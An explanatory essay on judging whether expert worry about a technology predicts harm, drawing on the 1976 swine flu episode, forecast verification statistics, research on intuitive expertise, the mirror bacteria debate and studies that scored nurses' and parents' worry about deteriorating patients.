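# When expert concern is a reliable guide to risk: conditions for trust and tests against the record

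## Stating a concern so that it can be judged

Expert concern is a judgement, by people who work on a technology, that the technology may cause serious harm, whether or not they give a probability. Toxicologists, reactor engineers, virologists and computer scientists have all voiced such judgements, sometimes long before anyone could count injuries. A minister or regulator who hears one has to give it some weight, despite knowing less about the technology than the researchers and not yet having the outcomes that would settle the matter. Waiting for those outcomes may mean letting the harm happen.

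How much weight expert concern deserves depends first on what exactly the experts claim. Nobody can check a worry that fits every possible outcome, and many worries are stated that way. The weight also depends on whether the experts' field gave them a chance to learn what is dangerous, and on how earlier alarms turned out.

### Concern, forecast, warning and recommendation

Officials and reporters easily mistake a concern for a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. A forecast puts a probability on a defined event by a given date. A warning is a message meant to make others pay attention, and it is worded for an audience. A recommendation names an action, so it also rests on costs and values, and a virologist may have no special knowledge of those.

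All four became mixed together in the United States in 1976, after a new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The strain resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg describe the episode in the National Research Council's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). A federal advisory committee on immunization met on 10 March. *Sencer Decides*, the book's chapter on the meeting, reports that most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not argue over these figures at the time. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza virologist, thought a pandemic very likely. Three days later David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, finished a memorandum in which he wrote of a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will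 kill one million Americans". Ten days later, the White House (1976) issued a public warning and a timetable for mass immunization.

Within five days, a claim of certainty had replaced private estimates of 2% to 20%. The claim also merged the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be severe. A committee member might have given a 2% chance that it would spread and a 2% chance that it would be severe if it did, which makes the chance of both 1 in 2,500. The claim lacked what Allan Murphy, a pioneer in the evaluation of weather forecasts, called consistency, meaning that a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. He distinguished consistency from quality (the match with events) and value (the help a forecast gives to someone making a decision), as WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* explains in its online guide.

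Vague wording can hide disagreement even among the people who agreed on the words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that approved it, had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour, but a senior reader at the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. No later event could have shown such an estimate to be wrong. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that writers still commonly prefer such phrases to numbers, even though people read them differently.

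Sencer's memorandum included an agent and a rough date: widespread swine influenza in 1976–77. A claim that events could contradict needs more detail. An example, with invented figures, would be that the Fort Dix virus (the agent) will pass from person to person among Americans under 50, who lack immunity to it (the pathway), and will kill at least 50,000 of them (the size) by the end of March 1977 (the date). The stated chance of this would be 3%, falling below 1% if no second outbreak appears by October (the observation that would count against it). This detail is useful because it lets a colleague dispute every part of the claim.

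One person at the March meeting, the public health professor Russell Alexander, did ask for the last part. He wanted to know at what point, given the progress of the disease and the preparations, the government would stop preparing to immunize everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. In a later chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg treat his question as the best substitute for numbers when experts refuse to give any. Sencer was proud of having refused, and many doctors then thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgement they could not call scientific. The argument for giving figures is that they let people compare their judgements. If two people write down 2% and 20%, they have to ask each other why. Without figures, someone who expects a mild pandemic and someone who fears a severe but improbable one can both vote for immunization and never find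 out that they disagree.

### Targeting and accuracy

Once experts have stated a concern, an official can judge its targeting and its accuracy. A concern is well targeted if it responds to the features of a technology that cause harm, rather than to features that merely alarm people. It is accurate if its strength matches how often the harm occurs and how severe it is.

A concern can be accurate without being well targeted, and the reverse. Suppose engineers worry that a new battery will leak corrosive fluid, but it catches fire instead. They named the right technology, so their warning would count as a success in a tally of which products did harm. But it would lead to a tighter seal, which does nothing to prevent fires. Suppose instead that they correctly trace the fire hazard to a thin separator between the electrodes, but expect one battery in a hundred to burn when the true figure is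 one in a million. Their concern is well targeted but very inaccurate. A regulator who believed the figure might ban a product that needed only a thicker separator.

The swine flu worry resembles the engineers' worry about the separator. The virus had passed between people at Fort Dix, and most of the population lacked immunity. Those facts made a pandemic possible, but they did not establish the million deaths in Mathews's letter.

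Poor accuracy is easier to deal with than concern about the wrong risk. If experts overstate risks by a consistent factor, an analyst can divide their estimates by that factor. But if the experts are worried about leaks and the analyst needs to know about fires, no such adjustment will help.

### The measures

Weather forecasters and physicians have standard measures for comparing judgements with outcomes, and most of them carry over to expert concern. The base rate is the share of all comparable cases in which the harm occurred, with or without a warning. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that experts worried about, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that they worried about. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or how many times as often experts worry when the danger is real as when it is not. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for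 clinicians, defines the ratio the same way for diagnostic tests and adds that it does not depend on how common the disease is.

The WMO gives the example of a made-up year of rain forecasts. Forecasters predicted rain on 82 of the 105 days when it fell, a hit rate of 78%, and on 38 of the 260 dry days, a false-alarm rate of 15%. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little over 5. Meteorologists also use the false alarm *ratio*, which is easily confused with the false-alarm rate. It is the share of rain forecasts not followed by rain, here 38 out of 120, or 32%. When an event is rare, a forecaster can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong in most of her warnings.

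Where experts give probabilities, their calibration and discrimination also matter. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risk ratings to cases that turn out to be harmful than to cases that do not. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. If she instead gives 90% to every harmful case and 60% to every harmless one, she discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, and her forecasts are still very useful to anyone who knows this pattern. Good discrimination is some evidence of good targeting, but not proof, because experts may be reacting to something that merely tends to accompany the harmful feature.

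The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Like the other measures, it requires a set of forecasts. If someone gave a 10% chance to a disaster that then happened, we would need her other forecasts to tell whether she is well calibrated or a very poor forecaster.

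### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of new technologies are seriously harmful, and that experts worry about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 technologies the numbers come out like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts worry | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Experts do not worry | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4. The chance of serious harm when the experts worry is 40 out of 230, or about 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in fewer steps by multiplying the odds before the warning by the likelihood ratio. This changes the odds from 5 to 95 to 20 to 95, which is a chance of 20 out of 115, or about 17%.

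These experts catch four dangers in five, but most of their worries are still about harmless things because the base rate is low. If the base rate were 1%, their worry would mean a 4% chance of harm, and if it were 20%, a 50% chance. The rain forecasters owed much of their success to a wet climate, in which rain fell on 29% of days. If rain fell on 5% of days, forecasters with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would be right in only 22% of their rain forecasts.

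The experts' worry is still informative. When they worry, the chance of harm rises from 5% to 17%, and when they do not, it falls to 10 in 770, or 1.3%. Suppose instead that the experts worried about 95% of the harmful technologies and 90% of the harmless ones. They would miss few harmful technologies, but their likelihood ratio would be barely above 1, so an official who heard their worry should still put the chance of harm at about 5%.

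Counting correct judgements would hide all this. The experts in the table classify 800 technologies correctly, while someone who never worried about anything would classify 950 correctly and miss every danger. The Brier score has a milder form of the same problem because, as WMO cautions, forecasters can easily score well without real skill when an event is rare. A forecaster who answers 5% every time scores 0.0475 here, and one who answers 17% when the experts worry and 1.3% when they do not scores 0.043.

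### When a concern that is probably wrong justifies action

At 17%, the experts' worry about any one technology is probably wrong. Whether to act on it is a separate question, for which meteorologists use the cost-loss rule. Taking a precaution costs C whether or not the harm would have occurred. Without the precaution, the loss it would have prevented, L, occurs with probability p, so the average loss is pL. The precaution costs less than going without it when C is less than pL, so the rule is to act when p exceeds C/L.

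Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies this to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a cry of "wolf" costs $60. If the wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, staying silent could cost $600. The boy should cry out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so up to nine in ten of his cries could be false even if he makes no mistake.

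The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 technologies. If a precaution costs $10 million and avoids a $100 million loss, the threshold is again 10%. The precaution is not worth buying at the 5% base rate, but it is worth buying after experts worry, when the probability of danger is 17%. A regulator who never acts loses $5 billion over the whole set. One who acts on every worry spends $2.3 billion on 230 precautions, 190 of them for technologies that were not dangerous. She also loses $1 billion to the ten dangers the experts missed, for a total of $3.3 billion.

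The rule assumes that the stated probability is accurate. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that users get the full value of a forecast only if its probabilities are calibrated. People who have sat through false alarms also stop responding to warnings, and Roulston and Smith include this effect in the model. Their simplest version assumes that the public complies less readily when the threshold for warnings is lower. The best threshold for a precaution that costs very little then rises from near zero to about 58%, so a forecaster might sensibly issue no warning about a risk she puts at 40%. This gives officials another reason to ask experts for their probabilities rather than rely only on their warnings.

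More than 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, and the disease never reappeared. This refutes Mathews's letter. It is little evidence against the committee members' estimates, since anyone who gives a pandemic a 2% or 20% chance expects not to see one. Nor does it prove that acting was wrong. According to the notes in the National Academies Press edition, some of the experts later gave their private probabilities anonymously to a study by Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976). The study estimated that an epidemic without preventive efforts could cost more than $6 billion. Sencer had put the cost of his programme at $134 million. Dividing the programme's cost by the epidemic's gives a threshold probability for acting of about 2%, the bottom of the range that most members had in mind.

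That division overstates the case for the programme, because it assumes that vaccination would have prevented the entire loss. In a fuller analysis, Schoenbaum and colleagues put the chance of an epidemic at 10% and found that offering vaccine to the whole population would not bring the largest net benefit. A programme for adults of 25 and over was economically justifiable if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The budget also left out the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses and sometimes kills. That risk became apparent only later, and the introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book recounts that officials withheld the vaccine after its use was linked with the syndrome.

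Neustadt and Fineberg accept that some positive response was inevitable in March 1976, but they criticize Sencer for combining several decisions into one. Manufacturers had to buy eggs within about two weeks to make the vaccine in time, but the government did not have to decide on mass injections by then. Most of the money, $100 million of the $134 million, was for the vaccine itself, while most of the medical risk lay in injecting it into some 200 million people. Because the stakes differed at each step, so did the threshold for going ahead, and the same modest probability could justify making the vaccine without justifying its use. They would have tied the injections to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

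## Checking whether experts in the field could have learned what is dangerous

The influenza specialists who advised the American government in March 1976 had studied the virus for years, but there had been only three pandemics that century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Three cases were too few to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for the specialists' worries. Most experts who worry about a new technology are in a similar position. An official who has no track record to check can still ask whether the experts' work ever gave them a chance to learn what is dangerous.

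### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when people have the chance to develop expert intuition. The two came from research traditions with opposite attitudes to experts. Klein studied skilled people at work, including fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined how it would go, and carried it out. One of his cases, quoted in the course notes *Expertise*, involved a lieutenant fighting a kitchen fire that did not respond to water as expected. He felt uneasy without knowing why and ordered his crew out of the house. The floor where they had been standing then collapsed.

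As a young man, Kahneman, who later studied systematic errors in judgement, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He learned from the training school's figures that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The two men expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, so an expert can have skilled intuitions only where there are patterns to store. The environment must therefore contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid and clear feedback. The cues need not make the outcome certain. Poker players never know which card is coming, but they can learn which bets are good.

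Kahneman and Klein hold that an expert's confidence cannot replace these conditions, because a skilled intuition and a baseless one feel the same to the person who has them. Confidence tends to depend on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality, so five reports that repeat one weak observation can make an expert confident. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that people who say they are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Meteorologists are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, but they forecast every day and learn the result within 24 hours.

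### How the learning works, and how it fails

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. A nurse notices a sign in an infant (the cue) and suspects an infection (the judgement). The test soon shows whether she was right (the outcome), and she gives that sign more or less weight the next time (the correction). When Klein's colleagues interviewed nurses, the nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Discussing particular cases revealed a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

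Nobody can learn this way if any step is missing. Experts who have no valid cue learn nothing from experience. Stock pickers have this problem, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Experts who make no definite judgement have nothing to compare with the outcome.

Outcomes are often only partly visible. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have done, so they cannot tell whether the qualities they look for make any difference. Similarly, a regulator who bans a product never finds out whether it was safe, so she cannot learn from a mistaken ban.

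Even people who see every outcome may fail to correct themselves. In an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991), MBA students made 20 offers for a company. In the standard version of this problem, the company is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $100 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. If he accepts $60, the company is worth $30 to him on average and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15. On average, the buyer loses a quarter of any accepted offer, so the best offer is nothing. The students saw the result of each offer immediately, but only 5 of the 72 found the answer, according to *Expertise*. The feedback was not very clear, because one accepted offer in three makes a profit by luck.

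Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is quick, clear and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands. The patients he picked fell ill because he had infected them, so anyone who scored his predictions against events would have thought him an excellent judge.

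### Which occupations do well

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task. Those who thought experts were poor judges had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who admired experts had mostly studied fields like physics, where the problem stays still while the expert works on it. His review sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed:

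| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

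The occupations in the first column tend to offer predictable outcomes, repeated practice and good feedback. A grain inspector judges thousands of similar samples, and someone can check her grading. An admissions officer predicts how an 18-year-old will behave over several years, and never learns what became of most of the applicants he rejected.

Kahneman and Klein think that most professions belong in the third column. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The next section covers hospitals that scored nurses' worry about patients. Those nurses were doing a task with quick feedback, which nurses do not get on everything they judge. For the same reason, an official should not read too much into the first column. Physicists are there because they are good at physics problems,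 which does not make them good at estimating the chance of a reactor accident.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested people whose work looks much more like technological forecasting. For his 2005 book, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to predict events, and he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over nearly two decades. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, so a person who knew nothing could give each a probability of 33%. The course notes *Expert Political Judgment* report that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, barely did better than someone using that method. They outperformed Berkeley undergraduates, but the more experienced experts did no better than the rest.

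Kahneman and Klein describe these experts as no better than untrained newspaper readers, which seems to conflict with the experts' lead over the undergraduates. The explanation is that Tetlock also had experts answer questions outside their specialities, as well-informed amateurs, and these amateurs did about as well as the specialists. General knowledge of politics helped a little, but specializing in the country or subject added almost nothing.

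Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That goes further than Tetlock's results, because experts can forecast badly even when useful information is available. They cite a review by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 comparisons between human judgement and simple formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 comparisons and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas can use weak cues because, unlike people, they apply them the same way every time. So even if experts' worries turn out to be uninformative, the data they were looking at may still be worth analysing.

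### Why new technologies give so little feedback

An expert on the dangers of new technologies usually has even less to learn from than Tetlock's forecasters did. If 5% of new technologies are seriously harmful, as in the earlier example, a specialist who closely follows ten of them in her career has a 60% chance of never seeing a harmful one. By comparison, the rain forecasters in the WMO's example saw 105 wet days in a single year.

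The few outcomes an expert does see may come too late for her to learn from them. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, and by then the people who approved its use have retired. After such a long delay, there are usually other possible causes, so it is also unclear what caused the harm. The technology changes too, so a warning sign in an early model may not indicate danger in a later one.

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A technology that causes an accident in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without one. Ruling out an accident rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million uses without an accident. So if nobody has had feedback on a new technology, experts who feel relaxed about it have no better basis for their intuitions than those who feel worried, and an official has no reason to favor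 the calmer group.

### What can stand in for feedback

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also infer a danger from what other people have learned. As Larrick and Feiler put it, a society learns which mushrooms are poisonous from the few people who ate them, and everyone else can learn it safely. Experts can anticipate a harm that has not yet happened from three kinds of evidence: near misses, experience with a closely similar technology, and a tested theory that predicts the harm.

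In a near miss, part of an accident happens but the rest does not. Suppose a chemical plant explodes only if a valve sticks and its backup also fails. If the valve sticks once in 100 starts and the backup fails once in 50 tests, the plant will explode about once in 5,000 starts. Engineers can estimate both rates within a few hundred starts and tests, without any explosions. Nuclear engineers have similarly estimated accident rates from near misses, and a later section compares their estimates with the accidents that followed.

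The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. If the dirt that jams the valve also blocks the backup half the time, the plant will explode once in 200 starts. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, hot gas had damaged the seals in shuttle booster rockets on several flights that landed safely. Some of the manufacturer's engineers saw this damage as a warning, while managers took the safe landings as a sign that the seals could tolerate it.

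Experience with a similar technology helps if the two share whatever causes the harm. Engineers who have seen thousands of older batteries burn can say something useful about a new one that has the same thin separator between its electrodes, but little about one that has only the same shape and customers. Even a close resemblance can mislead. Some of the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses had learned were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse with 20 years on an adult ward might have been reassured by the signs in a sick infant.

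A tested theory can predict a harm that nobody has seen. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will fall under a given load because others have tested the theory on many other structures. The danger is that people will use a theory outside its tested range. Larrick and Feiler give the example of the Gaussian copula, a formula that the financial industry used to estimate how closely the risks of different investments were linked. It was elegant and popular, but it left out how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell.

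### A concern that rests on theory: mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria, which do not exist, could be extremely dangerous. Many biological molecules could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems largely recognize bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses that keep bacterial numbers down. A mirror bacterium might escape both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

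The group included researchers who had been interested in making mirror cells, and they wrote that they had been sceptical of the danger at first. They thought the ability to make a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

None of the experts can have learned about the danger of mirror bacteria from experience, because there have been no outbreaks or near misses. They rely on general theory about how immune systems work and on laboratory work with mirror molecules. Mirror proteins, for example, resist the enzymes that digest ordinary proteins and tend to provoke weaker antibody responses.

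One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most of the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists reply that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that someone could engineer the bacterium to use ordinary sugars. This shows that it could grow in a flask, but it is harder to say whether it could grow fast enough in soil or in a human body. Another objection is that some immune defences do not depend on handedness. The scientists reply that people born with defects in one part of the immune system can become gravely ill even though the rest of it works. That is real experience with a similar case, but those patients are fighting ordinary bacteria, which are well adapted to living in humans.

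Another objection is that a ban would obstruct useful research to prevent something that may never be possible. Adamala and colleagues did not propose to stop work on mirror molecules, some of which could be used as long-lasting drugs. In 2025, researchers meeting in Paris and Manchester again discussed where work should stop. Much of the argument was about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins. These ribosomes would be useful to drug developers, but they would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

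The theory justifies taking the danger seriously, and researchers can test parts of it on mirror molecules without making a living cell. But the theory does not give a reliable probability of harm. Suppose the harm requires four things: someone makes the bacterium, it finds enough food, it evades immune defences, and it spreads widely. The chance of all four is 41% if each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, but 6% if each has a 50% chance. Nobody has had the practice needed to tell 50% from 80% on such questions.

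### Dividing a concern into parts

The experts have had much more opportunity to learn about some parts of the mirror bacteria argument than others. Immunologists have treated many patients with immune defects and seen the results. Chemists have made mirror proteins and can measure how quickly enzymes break them down. But nobody has watched a bacterium spread through an ecosystem in which almost nothing can attack it. Experts who forecast when someone will be able to build a mirror bacterium are predicting technological progress, and they must wait years for feedback.

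The swine flu decision also mixed questions that experts had learned to answer with questions they had little basis for answering. Virologists could identify the Fort Dix strain in the laboratory. They had done this kind of work many times, and others could check the results within days. They had only three earlier pandemics to go on in judging whether the strain would cause another. They had almost no way of anticipating the Guillain-Barré cases. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, so a trial with 5,000 volunteers would most likely have found none. An official who trusted the virologists to identify the strain had no reason to trust them equally about the chance of a pandemic or the vaccine's side effects.

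An official can check each part of a concern with the five questions below. If the answers are unfavourable, the experts' intuition adds little to the base rate, but the technology may still be dangerous.

- Are there signs that regularly come before the harm? Experts may say yes because they found such signs after past accidents, without checking how often the same signs appeared when nothing went wrong.
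- How often have the experts made this kind of judgement and learned the result? It is easy to count years in the profession instead, and someone can work for 30 years without seeing a single case of the harm.
- Was the feedback quick, clear and complete? Experts who remember many successes may never have seen what happened to the cases they rejected, or may have helped to cause the outcomes they predicted, as the typhoid doctor did.
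- If feedback was missing, does something else take its place? An analyst may accept a near miss without asking whether the remaining safeguards were independent, a similar technology that lacks the harmful feature, or a theory that nobody has tested under the new conditions.
- Is this the same task that the experts have practised? Eminence in a neighbouring task can hide the difference, and the experts may not notice it themselves.

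## Hospital wards, where worry itself has been scored

Nurses on hospital wards would answer most of those five questions well. Patients who are about to get seriously worse often show signs of it, and nurses see many patients a week. A nurse usually learns within a day whether the patient she worried about recovered, went to intensive care or died. Hospitals also record what happened to the patients nobody worried about. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of worries before the outcomes are known and calculate how often the worries were right, which makes the ward the clearest available test of concern.

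In many hospitals, a ward nurse who is worried about a patient can call a rapid response team, clinicians trained to treat patients who are suddenly deteriorating. The nurse's worry is the most common reason for these calls.

### The Worry Factor

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic to score their worry about every patient at the start of each shift, and again whenever it changed. The score, called the Worry Factor, ran from 0 to 4. Nurses gave a 0 or 1 if they did not think the patient was deteriorating, and a 2, 3 or 4 if they did, with higher scores for greater worry or certainty. They returned 93% of the expected forms, which covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift of about eight hours).

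Nurses rarely reported strong worry. At the start of a shift, they gave a score of 0 in 23,252 cases and a 3 or 4 in only 82, though they raised a score to 3 or 4 another 405 times during shifts. The researchers selected 492 potential deteriorations, in which the nurse had either given a 3 or 4, or given a 2 and asked a doctor or other provider to come. Three reviewers who had never met the patient then examined each case. In 380 cases (77%), a majority agreed that the patient had been deteriorating.

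The reviewers confirmed 79% of the cases flagged by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. One would expect this difference if nurses learn from feedback, although some less able nurses may also leave in their first year.

For 611 patient-shifts, a charge nurse, who supervises the unit, gave a separate score. The two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But about 98% of all start-of-shift scores were 0 or 1, so two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would agree more than 95% of the time. The charge nurses also scored only some of the patients, who may have been sicker than average, so we can't infer much from the 93% figure about how similarly the nurses judged patients.

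### Turning the scores into probabilities

The reviewers looked only at cases that a nurse had flagged, so their 77% doesn't account for dangers that nurses missed. Transfers to intensive care are a better test because the hospital recorded them for every patient. There were 76 transfers, along with 86 rapid response calls and 7 resuscitations. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer within 24 hours, and a score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4. In their discussion, Romero-Brufau and colleagues give a ratio of 40 for scores of 3 or more, but their results show that this is the ratio for a score of 4 alone.

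The 76 transfers are 0.24% of patient-shifts. Multiplying those odds by 17.8 gives a chance of about 4%, and by 40.4 about 9%. Both are probably too low, because a shift lasts eight hours and the ratios cover the following 24 hours. At three shifts a day, the nurses covered about 10,400 patient-days, so the transfer rate was 0.73% per patient-day. The published base rate is only 0.15% per patient-day, which is hard to reconcile with 76 transfers.

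| Base rate of transfer | After a score of 3 or 4 | After a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (published rate per patient-day) | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.24% (transfers divided by patient-shifts) | 4% | 9% |
| 0.73% (transfers divided by patient-days) | 12% | 23% |

Transfers to intensive care are so rare that more than three-quarters of even the strongest worries were not followed by one, whichever base rate is right. But a patient with a score of 4 was more than 30 times as likely to be transferred as the average patient.

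Most of these worries were correct. A patient can get worse and then recover after treatment on the ward, and the reviewers would count that as a true deterioration. A nurse who is right about three in four flagged patients can therefore look wrong about most of them if only admissions to intensive care are counted.

### What nurses respond to

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and found 170 descriptions of what had alarmed nurses, which they reduced to 37 signs in ten groups. Some of the signs are small changes in ordinary measurements, such as a slightly faster breathing rate than the day before. Monitors would not pick up many of the others, such as when a patient stops talking in full sentences, has cold feet, looks a little paler than usual, keeps pressing the buzzer, or has a feeling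 of impending doom. One group covers nurses simply knowing that something was wrong. Seven of the studies reported that nurses were worried before the patient's vital signs had worsened.

The review lists what makes nurses worry, which may differ from what predicts deterioration. Most of the studies collected nurses' own accounts or analysed emergency calls, so a sign such as cold feet, which many healthy people have, could appear on the list even if it is just as common in patients who recover. Researchers can tell which signs are useful only if nurses record them for all patients. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) describes a later scale that makes this possible. Nurses rate features such as skin colour, gaze and responsiveness from 0 to 2, and researchers can then compare the total with what happened to the patient.

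Many of the signs on Douw and colleagues' list are differences from how the patient normally looks or behaves. Massey, Chaboyer and Anderson (2017), in *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?*, likewise identified knowing the patient as one of four themes in how nurses recognize deterioration. A nurse may have known the patient for only two days. When the patient is a child, there is usually a parent or carer in the room who has known them for several years longer.

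### Parents as experts on one child

In 2020, staff at a health service in Melbourne began asking parents and other carers whether they feared that their child's condition was worsening. After triage, they repeated the question whenever they were about to measure the child's vital signs. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results, which the team had published in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Over 26 months, staff recorded nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children. Of the children whose carers reported concern at some point, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. In about 19% of cases, the concern came before any abnormal vital sign, typically by more than seven hours.

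According to Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for children's doctors, 4,721 carers voiced concern, and the odds of intensive care were 4.04 times as high for their children as for the rest. Some of this difference arose because concerned carers tended to have children who were already visibly ill. After Mills and colleagues adjusted for vital signs and other differences, the odds were 1.72 times as high. Carers' concern still had a stronger association with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign did. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports that concern had no clear link with death after adjustment, though very few of the children died.

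Based on the counts, parents voiced concern about roughly 48% of the children who went to intensive care and 19% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The nurses' ratio was far higher, at 17.8, but the two are not strictly comparable because the nurses' ratio covers the 24 hours after a score, while the parents' covers the whole visit.

*Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* (Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker result in a Finnish emergency department, where the parents of 2,375 children filled in a questionnaire before a doctor saw them. Parents were moderately or very worried about 91% of the severely ill children, but also about 82.5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a parent's worry raised the estimated chance of severe illness only from 24% to 26%. The absence of such worry was more informative, lowering the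 chance to about 14%.

The two questions differed. Most parents who take a child to an emergency department are worried, so asking on arrival whether they are worried hardly distinguishes one child from another. The Australian staff asked repeatedly about a change. Wording also made a difference in Finland, where the likelihood ratio rose to about 1.8 when the question was whether the child was particularly ill or something was seriously wrong, though this question identified only half of the severely ill children.

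These results suggest that expertise depends on which signs a person can recognize, as well as on training. A parent who has watched one child through hundreds of ordinary days and several colds can notice that the child is behaving differently this time, but has probably never seen sepsis and cannot say how dangerous the difference is. A paediatrician is better able to judge the danger but doesn't know how this child usually behaves. The parent's worry is therefore a good reason for the paediatrician to examine the child, but a poor basis for estimating the chance of death.

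### When worry produces the outcome

Staff often decide to send a patient to intensive care after hearing from a worried nurse, so her worry can help cause the outcome used to test it. When nurses at the Mayo Clinic raised a patient's worry score to 2, they contacted a doctor or other provider in 93% of cases, and when they raised it to 4, in 98%. If a nurse's alarm persuades a doctor to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, the transfer still counts as evidence that she was right.

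This problem is worse for rapid response calls, because worry alone can be the reason for a call. After a score of 4, a call followed within 24 hours 63% of the time, far more often than a transfer did. Much of that may be only because very worried nurses call for help.

A nurse's worry can also prevent a transfer. If she calls a doctor early and he treats the infection in time, the patient stays on the ward and her worry counts as a false alarm. The two errors push the likelihood ratio in opposite directions, and the published data don't show which is larger. The doctors had not been formally told about the scores, but they still heard from the nurses. Suppose that half of the transfers after a score of 3 or 4 would not have happened without the nurse's worry. With a base rate of 0.73%, such a score would still mean a 6% chance of a needed transfer, about eight times the average rate for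 all transfers. Transfers prompted by worry could therefore greatly exaggerate the nurses' accuracy without accounting for all of it.

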